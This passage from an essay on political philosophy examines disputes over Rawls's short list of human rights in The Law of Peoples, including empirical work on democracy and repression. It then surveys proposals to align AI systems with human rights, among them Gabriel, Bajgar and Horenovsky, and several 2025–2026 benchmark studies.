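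This reading is difficult to reconcile with Kazanistan. If equal justice for women were a condition of decency, Kazanistan would not have been decent before it reformed the position of women (p. 78), and Rawls never suggests this. He also gives no reason why a decent people may rank its members by religion but not by sex. *The Egalitarianism of Human Rights* (Buchanan 2010) calls Rawls's discussion of human rights "fragmentary," which is fair on this subject. The passages on pages 110 to 118 suggest that Rawls did not think a decent people could keep women subordinate, but he didn't include this in his list or his criteria, and nothing comparable protects the caste.

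### Letting persons choose the principles

So far the dispute has been about which wrongs the list covers. Liberal cosmopolitans also object to the way Rawls arrives at it. He lets representatives of peoples endorse the principles, and they argue that representatives of individual persons should choose them instead. In outline:

1. Individual persons are the ultimate units of moral concern. Churches, castes and peoples matter because of what they do for persons.
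2. Principles for the whole world must therefore be fair to persons, so those who choose the principles should represent persons.
3. The representatives do not know the sex, religion, caste or country of the person each of them represents.
4. A representative who accepted male rule or a caste system would risk placing her own client at the bottom of it. The representatives therefore choose equal basic liberties for everyone.
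5. Human rights then include these equal liberties, among them an equal liberty of conscience and equal political rights.

This is the global original position. Rawls describes it and cites Brian Barry, Charles Beitz, Thomas Pogge and David Richards as philosophers who seem to have taken this approach (p. 82). Several of them also use it to argue for a global principle of economic distribution, which Rawls rejects (pp. 115–118).

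In *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, Pogge (2004) notes that within a society, Rawls gives weight only to the interests of individuals and counts an association only so far as individuals identify with it, while among societies he gives weight only to the interests of peoples. Pogge finds no good reason for this difference. He argues that decent peoples don't provide one, because both liberal and decent peoples care about the good of their members (pp. 34, 69). The international original position could at least include the individual interests that both recognize.

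That last proposal would not produce the cosmopolitans' full list. Liberal and decent peoples both recognize an interest in a decent standard of living, the kind of interest Pogge mainly has in mind, but they don't both recognize an interest in political equality. Reaching equal liberties requires representing persons regardless of which interests their rulers acknowledge. Pogge's point about people at the bottom of a decent hierarchical society bears more directly on the caste. Rawls expects each people to live with the results of its own decisions, but Pogge objects that those at the bottom have to live with the results of decisions in which they had no part.

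The move to equal liberties in the fourth step is not automatic. Pogge recalls that *A Theory of Justice* allows extra votes for the well educated if they improve government in a way that makes the other liberties of the uneducated sufficiently more secure. A global original position might therefore permit some political inequality. It would not permit the inequality in Buchanan's example, since excluding the women and the caste makes neither group's other liberties more secure.

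Pogge doesn't think the original position is an adequate test in any case. He objects that it considers only how people fare and ignores how their institutions treat them, so a harm the law imposes counts no more than an equal harm the law fails to prevent. Under a caste system, a family that is poor because the law reserves good jobs for others has a complaint that an equally poor family under fairer laws does not have. A test that looks only at income would miss that complaint.

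Beitz (2000), in *Rawls's Law of peoples*, argues that Rawls differs from cosmopolitans mainly in treating whole societies as moral agents, with interests of their own and a capacity to take responsibility over time. Beitz expects this difference to matter most for the content of human rights and for international distribution. He also considers Rawls's theory a powerful challenge. Rawls tries to show that a view with more conservative premises leads to much the same policies as cosmopolitanism, and Beitz grants that nobody can tell how close the two views are until cosmopolitans have a theory as detailed as Rawls's.

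Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, an article from the same symposium, accepts more of Rawls's method. He finds it plausible that representatives of peoples should choose the principles that govern relations between states, but he objects that the populations of actual states are not peoples in Rawls's sense. Their members do not all share sympathies and a view of how their society should be governed, and many states contain minorities who reject the dominant view. A representative who knew this would want principles for conflicts between groups inside a state, and Rawls supplies none. Buchanan concludes that Rawls wrote rules for a vanished "Westphalian" world, in which sovereign states dealt with one another as self-contained units.

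This criticism is harder for Rawls to dismiss because it doesn't depend on representing persons instead of peoples. Pogge raises the related question of whether the Kurds, the Chechens or the Sami count as peoples, and whether membership in a people depends on passport, culture, descent or choice. The problem is acute for the caste. If its members reject the religion that ranks them, a representative of the whole people speaks mainly for those who rank them. If he speaks for the caste as well, he has a reason to ask for more than the short list of human rights.

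In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum reaches a similar conclusion from the idea of toleration. She argues that within a liberal society, Rawls's toleration means respecting persons and their different ideas of a good life, but between societies it means respecting groups, and lets the dominant group decide what the individuals living near it are entitled to. What a group may do to its members can therefore depend on a historical accident. A religious community that is a minority in a democracy cannot stop its women from voting, but the same community could if it had its own state. Like Tan's objection to Rawls's analogy with domestic toleration, this objection leaves Rawls free to give other reasons for tolerating decent peoples.

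### Whether Rawls answers the argument

Rawls replies that the global original position amounts to saying that all persons should have the equal rights of citizens in a constitutional democracy (p. 82). He thinks this leads back to the foreign policy he has already rejected, which is to gradually make every society liberal. That policy rests on the assumption that only a liberal society can be acceptable, and the mere possibility of a global original position does not show that this is true (pp. 82–83).

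This reply mostly addresses the foreign policy. The five-step argument concludes that each person is owed equal basic liberties. It needs a further premise to establish what other governments may do when a society fails to provide them. Rawls can't easily reject the conclusion about persons, because he agrees that a decent hierarchical society does not treat its members justly as free and equal citizens (p. 83). It is also unfair to say that cosmopolitans merely assume that nonliberal societies are unacceptable, because they infer this from a claim about the moral importance of persons, which Rawls accepts in his domestic theory.

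Other Rawlsians have tried to defend the choice of peoples directly. Katzer reports an argument from Leif Wenar, who notes that Rawls justifies principles for a democracy by drawing on ideas already in its public culture, such as the idea that citizens are free and equal. Wenar argues that a theory for the world should begin with peoples because the world's public culture contains many ideas about how peoples should treat one another and few about how persons should.

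That would be a good reason if the description were accurate, but the Universal Declaration is about as public as an international document can be, and it is almost entirely about persons. Wenar could answer that governments take each other's sovereignty more seriously than the Declaration. This may be true, but it shows at most that starting with peoples is defensible. Philip Pettit, whom Katzer also cites, reads Rawls's peoples as collective agents formed by shared ideas about justice, but this reading doesn't help where the caste does not share those ideas.

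Freeman appeals instead to the special importance of living in a society. Members of a society live under rules the state enforces and have no real choice about taking part. Without some society they would have no language, property or culture, and could not develop as moral persons. Cooperation between countries is useful, but it is mostly voluntary and rests on treaties. Freeman concludes that principles of social justice apply within societies, and that cosmopolitans are wrong to treat membership in a society as morally secondary.

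He may well be right, and his point helps explain why fellow citizens owe one another things they do not owe foreigners. But the women and the caste in Buchanan's example make their claims against their own society. They live under its laws, cannot avoid them, and are shaped by its institutions. If demands of justice arise from these facts, their society owes them full justice, and Freeman agrees that Rawls thinks every society owes this to its members. Freeman's argument therefore strengthens their complaint, but it does not settle whether outsiders should call the failure a violation of human rights, or what outsiders may do about it.

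Defenders of Rawls often respond to this objection by warning of coercion. Freeman asks whether it is reasonable to make liberal and egalitarian norms a condition of peaceful coexistence with decent societies. Katzer calls this a straw man, since violations of liberal rights are not a reason for war in existing human rights practice or in the views of Rawls's prominent critics. Nussbaum distinguishes justifying a norm from implementing it. For example, one can hold that every country ought to educate its girls and still deny that other countries may force it to. Buchanan, according to Cuffaro, divides human rights into two tiers, and only violations of the first would warrant intervention.

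Cuffaro finds this proposal puzzling because Buchanan, who had accused Rawls of redefining human rights as those whose violation justifies intervention, now appears to define his own first tier in the same way. Any inconsistency does little damage to Buchanan's position. He objects to Rawls reserving the name "human rights" for the first tier, and he can still accept that some violations are serious enough to justify force. With two tiers, he can say that a society violates women's human rights when it refuses to educate them, without implying that anyone may impose an embargo.

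Rawls can still reply that he objects to more than force. He thinks governments should not even offer each other subsidies to liberalize (p. 85), and an official judgment that a decent people violates human rights would presumably be worse. This reply has some strength for Kazanistan, whose government listens to everyone and has improved the position of women, but much less for Buchanan's society, which silences the people the judgment is meant to help.

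Rawls accepts a milder kind of pressure in his discussion of burdened societies. He says that well-ordered peoples may make their assistance conditional on the forms of consultation needed to protect women's human rights, and that this would not improperly undermine the society's religion or culture (pp. 110–111). Donors may therefore insist, without using force, on a political voice for women, which is not on the short list. A richer society that treated women the same way would escape this pressure only because it did not need the aid.

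## Governments without elections: can the short list be kept without democracy?

Rawls lets donors insist on consultation with women because he thinks it protects women's human rights. Some critics argue similarly that everyone's human rights need elections. They leave the short list as it is but claim that only liberal democracies reliably protect the rights on it. Rawls records this objection himself (p. 79). Even someone who does not think political equality is owed for its own sake could demand elections if governments without them keep failing to prevent murder, slavery and starvation.

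### Rawls's reply and his concession

Rawls replies that his question about societies like Kazanistan is conceptual, so it does not depend on whether any exist (p. 75, n. 16). He grants that full democratic and liberal rights may be necessary to prevent violations of human rights. He adds that if history and social theory showed that hierarchical regimes are always or nearly always oppressive and deny human rights, then "the case for liberal democracy is made" (p. 79).

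Statistics about actual governments cannot refute the claim that liberal peoples should tolerate a decent people if one exists. But Rawls also says that his theory depicts an achievable social world (p. 6), and that something like Kazanistan, his imagined decent people, is the best people can realistically hope for (p. 78). He thinks a decent government is viable as long as its rulers do not favor the rich or come to enjoy power for its own sake (p. 75). Supporters of elections doubt that rulers whom nobody can remove will meet this condition for long, and if they are right, Kazanistan is not achievable.

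Rawls also leaves it unclear whether the case for liberal democracy would be a reason to count democracy as a human right, or only a reason to expect that no hierarchical society will ever honor the rights already on the list.

### Christiano's argument

The philosopher Thomas Christiano takes the more ambitious view. Christiano (2011), in *An Instrumental Argument for a Human Right to Democracy*, argues as follows:

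1. Everyone has certain very urgent and widely accepted human rights.
2. Democracies normally protect these rights reliably.
3. Nondemocracies and partial democracies reliably fail to protect them.
4. Everyone therefore has a moral right to democracy, because of the protection it gives to the other rights.

He thinks another argument treats democratic rights as fundamental but needs more controversial premises. He holds that the right to democracy does not interfere with a people's collective self-determination.

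*Global Justice as Fairness* (Hoitink 2013) summarizes Christiano's evidence for the second and third steps. Christiano concentrates on rights of personal integrity, such as freedom from torture, political murder and imprisonment for one's views. He claims that democracy with equal rights to vote and run for office is "normally necessary" to protect these rights, given ordinary human motives, knowledge and rationality. His evidence is that democracy and respect for these rights occur together, that democracy matters as an independent variable, and that respect for rights tends to improve after a country becomes democratic.

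Two datasets supply most of this evidence. The Polity IV scale rates governments from −10 to 10 on political participation, competition for office and judicial checks on the executive. The Political Terror Scale rates violations of personal integrity from 1 (rare) to 5. Protection improves steeply once a country reaches 8 on the Polity scale, sometimes after a delay of up to five years. But the Polity score combines courts with elections, so the correlation can't show which of them protects people.

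### Statistical studies of repression

Davenport and Armstrong (2004), in *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights*, support the idea of a threshold. Most earlier studies found that repression falls steadily as democracy increases. Using methods that do not assume a linear relationship, Davenport and Armstrong examined the years 1976 to 1996 and found that democracy has no effect on human rights violations until it reaches a certain level. Above that level, violations fall roughly in line with further increases in democracy.

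This counts against Rawls, because a consultation hierarchy without competitive elections would probably fall below the threshold, and the result gives no reason to expect such a society to be gentler than an ordinary dictatorship. But the governments below the threshold include military juntas, personal dictatorships and one-party states, and few of them resemble Kazanistan. Rawls could reply that the study tests autocracy in general, not the institutions he describes. His critics could answer that if such institutions are rare, they are probably difficult to sustain.

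In *Peace by Piece*, a study of 144 countries over the same years, Armstrong and Davenport tried to separate the parts of democracy. They assume that leaders weigh the costs and benefits of repression, and they distinguish three ways in which democracy may restrain leaders. Citizens can punish them, for instance by voting them out. Other institutions can block them. Leaders may also become used to communication and compromise, which they call exchange. The political scientist R. J. Rummel had predicted that exchange would have the largest effect, but *Peace by Piece* found that blocking had a larger effect than either punishment or exchange.

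Kazanistan relies heavily on consultation. Its rulers must listen and reply, but they make the final decision themselves. Its judges can block some measures, which counts in its favor. However, Armstrong and Davenport also found that the competitiveness of political participation predicts repression better than any other single factor, including constraints on the executive. Kazanistan has no open competition for power. No single institution meaningfully reduced repression by itself, so the study does not support relying on elections or courts alone.

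Wealth does not seem to explain the pattern. Armstrong and Davenport report that thirty years of statistical research had identified only two factors that reduce human rights violations, democracy and economic development, and that democracy has a much larger effect. Miller (2015), in *Is there a human right to democracy?*, cites a comparison of countries with annual incomes below $2,000 per person, in which democracies do better than autocracies on child mortality and secondary school enrollment.

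The measures themselves are a bigger problem. Miller points out that the Freedom House index, another common measure of democracy, includes equality before the law and freedom of religious expression. A country that protects these rights therefore scores as more democratic by definition. The review in *When do democracies repress less* (2021) reports a related worry that Polity scores overlap with measures of violent conflict. This makes it hard to separate the effects of democracy from those of peace. The measure of political competition may have a similar flaw, because crushing opponents may itself lower a government's score.

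Evidence about established democracies also offers little guidance on how to become one. In *The Promise of Democratic Pacification*, Davenport studied 137 countries from 1976 to 1996 and found that democracy generally reduces both state killing and political restrictions, but democratization tends to increase them, especially the restrictions. Miller draws on Amy Chua's *World on Fire* for one explanation. Where a poor ethnic majority lives beside a richer minority, such as the Chinese in Indonesia, a candidate may win votes by threatening the minority. Miller thinks elections are especially dangerous in poor, divided societies without strong courts.

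### Famine

The best-known argument of this kind concerns subsistence, which is on Rawls's list. Amartya Sen claims in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent country with a democratic government and a relatively free press. Because the claim covers all such countries, a single clear exception would refute it. Rawls accepts that political failures often cause famines, but he also blames the absence of *decent* government (p. 9), and a government can be decent without being democratic.

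Miller objects that Sen groups together regular elections, opposition parties and newspapers that can criticize the government. Sen gives particular weight to the press, which keeps the government informed about distant regions, though he also thinks that elections give rulers an incentive to act. Miller notes that Britain had all three features in 1832, when only about 5 percent of the population could vote. Sen's evidence therefore does not show that preventing famine requires equal votes.

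The British example supports Miller less than it seems to. Ireland was part of the United Kingdom during the famine of the 1840s, which Rawls mentions on the same page, and Parliament, parties and newspapers did not prevent it. One case cannot show that a wider franchise would have saved Ireland, whose people were also disadvantaged by being ruled from London. But it is a reason to doubt that a free press and elections are enough when only a small part of the population can vote.

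### Exceptions to the pattern

Hoitink looked for governments that contradict Christiano's claims, using scores from the same two scales in May 2012. He found fourteen countries that scored well on political terror but below 7 on the Polity scale. He also found eleven that had stayed at 8 or above on the Polity scale for at least five years and still scored badly on terror. The table lists some of each.

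| Country | Polity score (10 is most democratic) | Political Terror Scale (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | −10 | 1 |
| Oman | −8 | 1 |
| Kuwait | −7 | 2 |
| Singapore | −2 | 1 or 2, depending on the source |
| Bhutan | 3 | 2 |
| Brazil | 8 | 4 |
| India | 9 | 4 |
| Israel | 10 | 4 |

Hoitink accepts that the good nondemocracies are unusual, but thinks there are too many of them, with too much in common, to dismiss as anomalies. Most are small in territory and population. The badly rated democracies tend to be large, and six of them together had over a quarter of the world's population. Size may therefore explain some of both results, since a country of a billion people has many more police stations where abuses can occur.

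These exceptions count against the claim that governments without full democracy nearly always torture and kill, but they do not show that such governments honor Rawls's whole list. The terror scores cover political imprisonment, torture and killing, so a country can score well while employers hold workers in conditions close to forced labor. A country may also score well because people are too frightened to give the police any reason to arrest them.

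A rating for a single year doesn't test reliability either. A good ruler may have a bad successor, whom his subjects have no regular way to remove without elections. Democracies can deteriorate too. The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces the Polity data, rated the United States 5 at the end of 2020, below its threshold of 6 for a democracy. Hoitink had found it rated 10 eight years earlier. The center lost its American government funding in 2020 and has withheld or delayed further updates, so anyone extending these studies to the present needs another measure.

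### Oman, Qatar and Bhutan

A few scholars have tried to name real decent peoples. In 2006, the political scientist Michael Doyle suggested several Gulf monarchies and perhaps Bhutan, and thought Oman the best fit. Förster (2012), in *Decent Peace, Stability and Justice*, searched more widely, covering 2000 to 2009. She relied mainly on country profiles, US State Department reports and Freedom House. She excluded democracies, governments that lasted less than five years, and any that failed to grant one of the four groups of rights on Rawls's list. Since no real government meets Rawls's ideal, she examined the remaining nine for "aspiring" decent societies that come reasonably close. Qatar and Singapore qualified, and so did Oman, though with deficits.

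The results for Oman in that decade, taking Rawls's criteria in turn, were these:

- **Peaceful conduct abroad.** Förster did not use this to select countries, because she regards a peaceful foreign policy as a result of decent institutions at home. That assumes a connection which a test of real cases ought to examine.
- **A political role for members.** The sultan ruled as an absolute monarch and appointed the cabinet. From 2003 all adult citizens could vote for a Consultative Council, which could question some ministers and comment on economic and social legislation, but had no authority over defense, security or foreign affairs. Citizens could also take complaints to a local governor, or to the sultan on his annual tour of the country.
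- **Officials' good faith.** Förster dropped this criterion because she found no satisfactory way to measure it. Where the ruler appoints the judges, their support for the system proves little.
- **Human rights.** The government generally respected the core rights, which a royal decree of 1996 guaranteed within the limits of Islamic and customary law. It allowed religious practice that did not disturb public order. The law prohibited discrimination, including by sex and ethnic origin, but the government did not enforce it effectively.

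Oman's institutions resemble a consultation hierarchy, but Förster did not test for the duty to answer dissent, on which Rawls's case for respect largely depends. A government could meet her standard for participation through elections, parties, representative institutions or access to officials, even if it ignored everything people told it. Oman's record is also weak evidence of reliability, since the sultan granted both the guarantee of rights and universal suffrage by decree.

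Förster says that Qatar qualifies only on a weak interpretation of the list's requirement of formal equality, which is the interpretation Rawls's text supports. By law, a man's testimony in court could count for as much as that of two women, though judges tended to go by credibility, and sisters inherited half as much as their brothers.

Qatar's treatment of foreign workers is harder to excuse. They made up about three quarters of the workforce and needed their employer's consent to leave the country, so an employer could make them work longer than they wished. Qatar's good score on political terror does not measure this problem. Förster judges that Qatar passes because the law banned forced labor and a government board helped victims. This seems too generous, since the government's own rules on leaving gave employers the power to keep people working. Rawls's list includes freedom from forced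 occupation, and he says that human rights bind every society (pp. 80–81), so Qatar could not answer this objection by saying that the workers were not members of its people.

Doyle's other candidates did worse. Förster excluded Kuwait, which scores 2 in Hoitink's table, because there were repeated reports of police abusing detainees and the government seldom published the results of its investigations. Bahrain failed for similar reasons.

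Rawls hoped that decent societies would reform themselves. Bhutan is evidence that a monarchy can introduce elections peacefully, but it supports Rawls's hope less well because it may not have been decent before the change. Its king led the move from absolute monarchy to parliamentary government, and voters first elected a National Assembly in 2008. One party won 44 of the 47 seats, and both parties supported the monarchy. Förster left Bhutan out of her main comparison because its institutions were still changing. She thinks it might qualify as decent, but reports that police tortured people from refugee camps whom they had arrested over bomb attacks, and that the government denied citizenship, and so the vote, to some of the Lhotshampas, a minority of Nepali origin.

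Förster's findings stop at 2009, so they cannot establish that any of these countries is decent today. Even for that decade, the most plausible case, Oman, counts as decent only if one relaxes Rawls's standards and leaves two of his criteria untested.

### Adding democracy to the list or narrowing the set of decent peoples

If the evidence became strong enough to satisfy Rawls's condition on page 79, liberal peoples could add democracy to the list as a protection for the other rights. They would have precedents such as the right to a fair trial, which is also valuable largely for what it prevents. Or they could leave the list unchanged and conclude that hardly any society without elections satisfies it.

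If democracy were added to Rawls's list of human rights, every unelected government would violate human rights by definition, however well it treated people. Kazanistan and every benevolent absolutism would lose their protection against sanctions, and Rawls's separate thresholds for immunity and equal standing would nearly merge. Yet the reason for adding democracy was that people without it tend to suffer torture or hunger, and nobody in Kazanistan does. Hoitink doubts on similar grounds that Oman and Singapore violate their citizens' human rights merely by lacking full democracy, though he would accept democracy as a "supporting right" if the evidence for it proved strong.

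Miller argues that people do not have a human right to everything that makes their other rights more secure. A supporting right has to be essential, and it should demand no more than the protection requires. He cites Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman, who contrast democracy with due process, without which people would live in constant insecurity. Christiano's best answer is that democracy is more than helpful, because he thinks other systems reliably fail to protect these rights. The disagreement depends on how seriously one takes the exceptions, and on whether equal votes protect rights in ways that courts, a free press and a more limited vote could not.

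Miller proposes a right to political inclusion instead. It would give everyone some power to check their rulers, for example by removing them from office or rejecting their decisions in a referendum, but it would not require equal votes or majority rule. It fits the evidence better than a right to consultation because it gives people more than a chance to be heard. It would still exclude Kazanistan, where members can neither remove their rulers nor reject their decisions.

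Someone can leave democracy off the short list of human rights and still hold that justice requires it. Joshua Cohen takes this position in *Is there a Human Right to Democracy?*, arguing that human rights are only some of the rights that justice includes. On this view, a government without elections is unjust, but it violates human rights only if it also does something like torture prisoners or let people starve.

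The present evidence supports counting fewer peoples as decent rather than adding rights to the short list. It shows that full democracies usually protect people better, but not that every government without elections fails to honor the list. Davenport's findings also suggest that pressure to democratize could increase repression for a time. Liberal peoples would still have good reason to distrust any unelected government that claims to honor the list. Before recognizing it as an equal, they could ask it to admit independent observers to its prisons, courts and workplaces, and to keep admitting them when a new ruler takes over.

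## Proposals to align AI with human rights: a long list or a short one

Rawls wrote for governments deciding how to treat other governments. A company that offers an artificial intelligence (AI) system in many countries faces a similar problem. Alignment means making such a system behave in accordance with human values, intentions or principles, and people in Norway and Oman disagree about many of these. If the company built liberal values into its system everywhere, it would impose them on people who reject them, but if it followed prevailing local values, it might help officials persecute a minority. Several writers have proposed human rights as a minimum for every country, but they disagree about which rights to include.

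### Gabriel's case for global principles

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, looks for principles that people with different beliefs could each endorse for their own reasons. He takes this idea of an overlapping consensus from Rawls. He argues that the task is not to find the true moral theory and build it into machines, because even if someone found that theory, other people could reasonably reject it, and building it into a powerful technology could let some people dominate others.

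A developer could align each AI system with the principles of the society that uses it. Gabriel thinks this works up to a point. Americans, for example, have criticized algorithms that recommend parole decisions for departing from their own justice system's idea of fairness. He cites Rawls for the view that nonliberal societies might also endorse principles of justice through an internal overlapping consensus. But in Rawls's own account, some members of a decent people may reject the religion or philosophy behind its institutions, which makes such a consensus less certain.

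Gabriel gives three reasons for wanting global principles as well:

1. Societies have different public ideas of justice, and some accept practices that are oppressive or harmful to life. Governing a territory does not give someone the right to decide how AI is used there, so developers may need to build in limits even where a harmful practice has wide support.
2. Decent people who hold different moral beliefs often come into conflict. Aligning each system with its own society's morality could reproduce these conflicts.
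3. Developers may be unable to divide advanced AI neatly into national versions. The internet's basic design still affects how people use it everywhere, despite governments' efforts to localize it.

If countries can train or adapt their own models, the third reason becomes weaker but the first becomes stronger, because a government with its own version has more opportunity to use it for oppression. The first reason is also the closest to Rawls, who uses human rights to limit how far societies may differ and still be acceptable (p. 80).

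Gabriel turns to human rights for the content of these principles. He reports that most people agree in practice that everyone deserves some protection from violence and bodily interference. The common ground may also include nutrition, shelter, health care and education, and he cites support for human rights in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought. Rawls's right to subsistence covers food and presumably shelter, but his list omits health care and education. If Gabriel is right about the common ground, a consensus could support more rights than Rawls lists. Part of Gabriel's evidence is that international law recognizes rights to these goods. This shows that governments have formally accepted the rights, but not that they would let outsiders hold them to these commitments.

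Gabriel then identifies a trade-off between negative rights, which require others to refrain from something, such as killing or imprisoning a person, and positive rights, which entitle people to receive something, such as schooling. Negative rights have wide support but only rule actions out, so they give a designer little help deciding what a system should try to achieve. Positive rights give more guidance but have much less support in practice.

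He concludes that it may be premature to speak of an overlapping consensus about AI, mostly because of problems he found in existing codes of AI ethics. A review of 84 such documents had found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But these words meant different things in different documents, the largest share of the documents came from companies, and few came from Africa, Central Asia or South and Central America. This criticism applies less to human rights, which have a longer history and more detailed texts. But it still applies, since a government can endorse equality before the law and mean only that officials should apply a discriminatory statute consistently.

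### Negative rights as limits on what a system does

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, accept one side of this trade-off. They use human rights only to limit how an AI system may pursue its goals, not to set those goals. In their proposal, an international convention would specify the protected rights, and adjudicators would decide whether a given behavior complies with them. Developers would train AI systems to predict those decisions and discard any plan that would probably violate a right. The adjudicators would hear only a small minority of cases directly.

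They choose negative rights because binding international regulation needs values that most governments already endorse, and because they think states, not AI systems, are the natural providers of things like education. They would begin with the most widely supported rights, such as the right to life and the protection of property.

This sounds like Rawls's list, but his list does not separate negative rights from positive ones. It includes subsistence, which is a positive right at least when it requires someone to supply food, and leaves out freedom of expression, which is a negative right. Negative rights are also not always more widely accepted than positive ones. For example, a government may censor newspapers while paying for every child's schooling. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore rely on two tests, whether a right is negative and whether it already has wide support. The second probably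 does more to keep their initial list short.

Their proposal also has a technical advantage, because a system that learned from decided cases would not need a complete rulebook. Gabriel notes that the most promising methods for making a system respect limits require someone to specify those limits fully in advance, and even then the system respects them only approximately. But governments would still have to agree on the convention and the adjudicators, which would revive much of the dispute about the list. Bajgar and Horenovsky offer a framework rather than a working method, and they assume that future systems will be good at predicting the effects of their actions.

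### Human rights as necessary but not sufficient

Prabhakaran, Mitchell, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) use the whole Universal Declaration as their example in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*. They worry that researchers in Western institutions, often without noticing, build their own values into systems that the rest of the world uses. They think that stating these values openly would let other people contest them, and that human rights seem the best place to start.

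They accept the objection that rights cannot express everything that matters, such as collective goods or a fair distribution of wealth, but reply that respect for human rights is necessary, though not sufficient, for the ethical design of AI. They answer the objection that human rights are a Western imposition by saying that Western governments have sometimes used them strategically, but that anticolonial movements and opponents of authoritarian governments have used them too. The committee that drafted the Declaration included representatives from China, Chile, India, Lebanon and the Soviet Union.

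Rawls also calls his list necessary but not sufficient (p. 80), but his list is much shorter than the Declaration. If the whole Declaration is necessary, a system used in Kazanistan has to respect Articles 2 and 21, which Kazanistan violates by reserving high office for Muslims. Prabhakaran and colleagues mention the Arab Spring, in which people claimed human rights against their own governments. This is good evidence that individuals in many cultures want the longer list. But their evidence doesn't settle whether requiring that list is fair to Kazanistan, because Rawls was looking for agreement among peoples, whose representatives would also take into account the interests of rulers and dominant groups.

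The table compares the proposals with Rawls's list. Prabhakaran and colleagues include every right in it because they start from the Declaration.

| Right | Rawls's short list | Gabriel's common ground | Bajgar and Horenovsky | Prabhakaran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from violence | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the start | Yes |
| Personal property | Yes | Not named | Yes, from the start | Yes |
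| Food and shelter | Yes, as subsistence | Possibly | No | Yes |
| Health care and education | No | Possibly | No | Yes |
| Free expression | No | Not named | A candidate, as a negative right | Yes |
| Equal political rights | No | Not named | Unclear | Yes |

### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has tried to find out what a long list would do in practice. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), Anthropic had already drawn on the Declaration, among other sources, for the constitution in its initial experiments. A constitution here is a written set of principles that a developer uses to train a model. *Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?* (2026), by Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran of Google, reports a test of the Declaration as a source of training feedback. The researchers gave two small models 100 simulated failures by AI agents, which are systems that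 plan and use software tools instead of only answering questions. The models assessed each failure twice, once by human rights principles and once by safety rules that combined 8 government policies and 16 corporate guidelines.

In one scenario, an agent misses an earlier Japanese description of a surgical suture and wrongly tells the user that the design can be patented. Feedback based on the safety rules was to add disclaimers and recommend a patent lawyer. Feedback based on the human rights principles also cited the right to health, because a patent might make the suture unaffordable, and suggested considering humanitarian licensing. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues compared the feedback but did not retrain an agent on it, so they have not shown that such training would work. Still, the example illustrates how a positive right can guide a system, as Gabriel expected. Rawls's list omits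 the right to health, but using it here penalizes no one, since the user can ignore the suggestion.

*Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) argues for paying more attention to these two kinds of rights, which lists of civil liberties tend to neglect. It warns that global AI governance will otherwise favor some cultures and levels of development over others. This casts doubt on the assumption that a shorter list is always more respectful of non-Western societies, since the rights cut first include some that those societies might want most.

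Other studies examine how existing models treat the rights in the Declaration. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, then translated them from English into seven other languages. They asked eleven models to rate their support for each restriction from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones, and were more accepting in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

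These results concern models from 2025 or earlier. Supporting a restriction is not always a mistake, because some of the scenarios involve minor limits during emergencies. Two people who graded a sample of the answers gave the same score only 56 percent of the time, though their scores were within one point of each other in 95 percent of cases. Still, a minimum that depends on the user's language does not protect everyone equally. Samway and colleagues also found that telling a model to defend either individual rights or government authority substantially shifted its answers. Whatever commitment to human rights those models had did not work as a minimum, because an instruction could override it.

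*UDHRBench* (2026), another test based on the Declaration, found the clearest problems with Articles 4 and 5, on slavery and torture. International law permits no exceptions to either, but models sometimes reasoned as if the right safeguards could make a violation acceptable. This suggests limiting a short list to rights that nothing can outweigh, a criterion Rawls did not use. Such a list would work well as a floor, and hardly anyone would call it parochial. But it would be shorter than Rawls's, since governments may tax property and ration food in a shortage, and it would not protect someone fined for praying.

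#### A floor without human rights

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also want a floor, but one made of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness rather than rights. Above that floor, they would let systems adapt to local conventions and to reasonable disagreements, such as the one between individualism and collectivism. They argue that developers should not train AI on whatever values people happen to hold, because very large populations hold values that the companies reject. They report that sex between consenting adults of the same sex is a crime in 67 countries, and that parents may lawfully hit their children in over 130 jurisdictions.

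Kazeev and Phan say that commitments of this kind keep an AI system from endorsing caste segregation, but it's hard to see how theirs would. They define lawfulness as officials applying rules predictably and impersonally, whatever a particular statute requires. A caste law can satisfy this, as it can satisfy Rawls's formal equality, and accuracy does not rule out a religious defense of caste. They also admit that gender roles lack the kind of external benchmark their floor requires. Their proposal therefore has much the same gap as Rawls's list. It also does not name life or liberty, although they assume that other safety limits would remain.

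#### Choosing a procedure instead of a list

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling move away from looking for an existing consensus and argue that developers should align AI with principles that come out of fair processes and can vary with context. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a participatory process for writing and revising the constitution of a national model. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Tan and colleagues doubt that written principles are enough, because a list leaves out the reasons behind each item and so gives a system little help in reasoning about new situations.

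*The Law of Peoples* seems to have had little influence on this literature. Writers on AI more often use Rawls's theory of justice within one society. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026), for example, asks whether a language model could stand in for the impartial choosers in the original position. This leaves open whether Rawls's reasons for a short list for peoples also support a short list for AI.

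### Whether Rawls's reasons for a short list apply to AI

#### The danger of force

The risk of sanctions and war gives Rawls a reason to keep his list short. An AI assistant's refusal to write a document carries no such risk. The person who asked can write it without help or use another tool, and a mistaken refusal usually does much less harm than a mistaken embargo. This favors a longer list for AI assistants.

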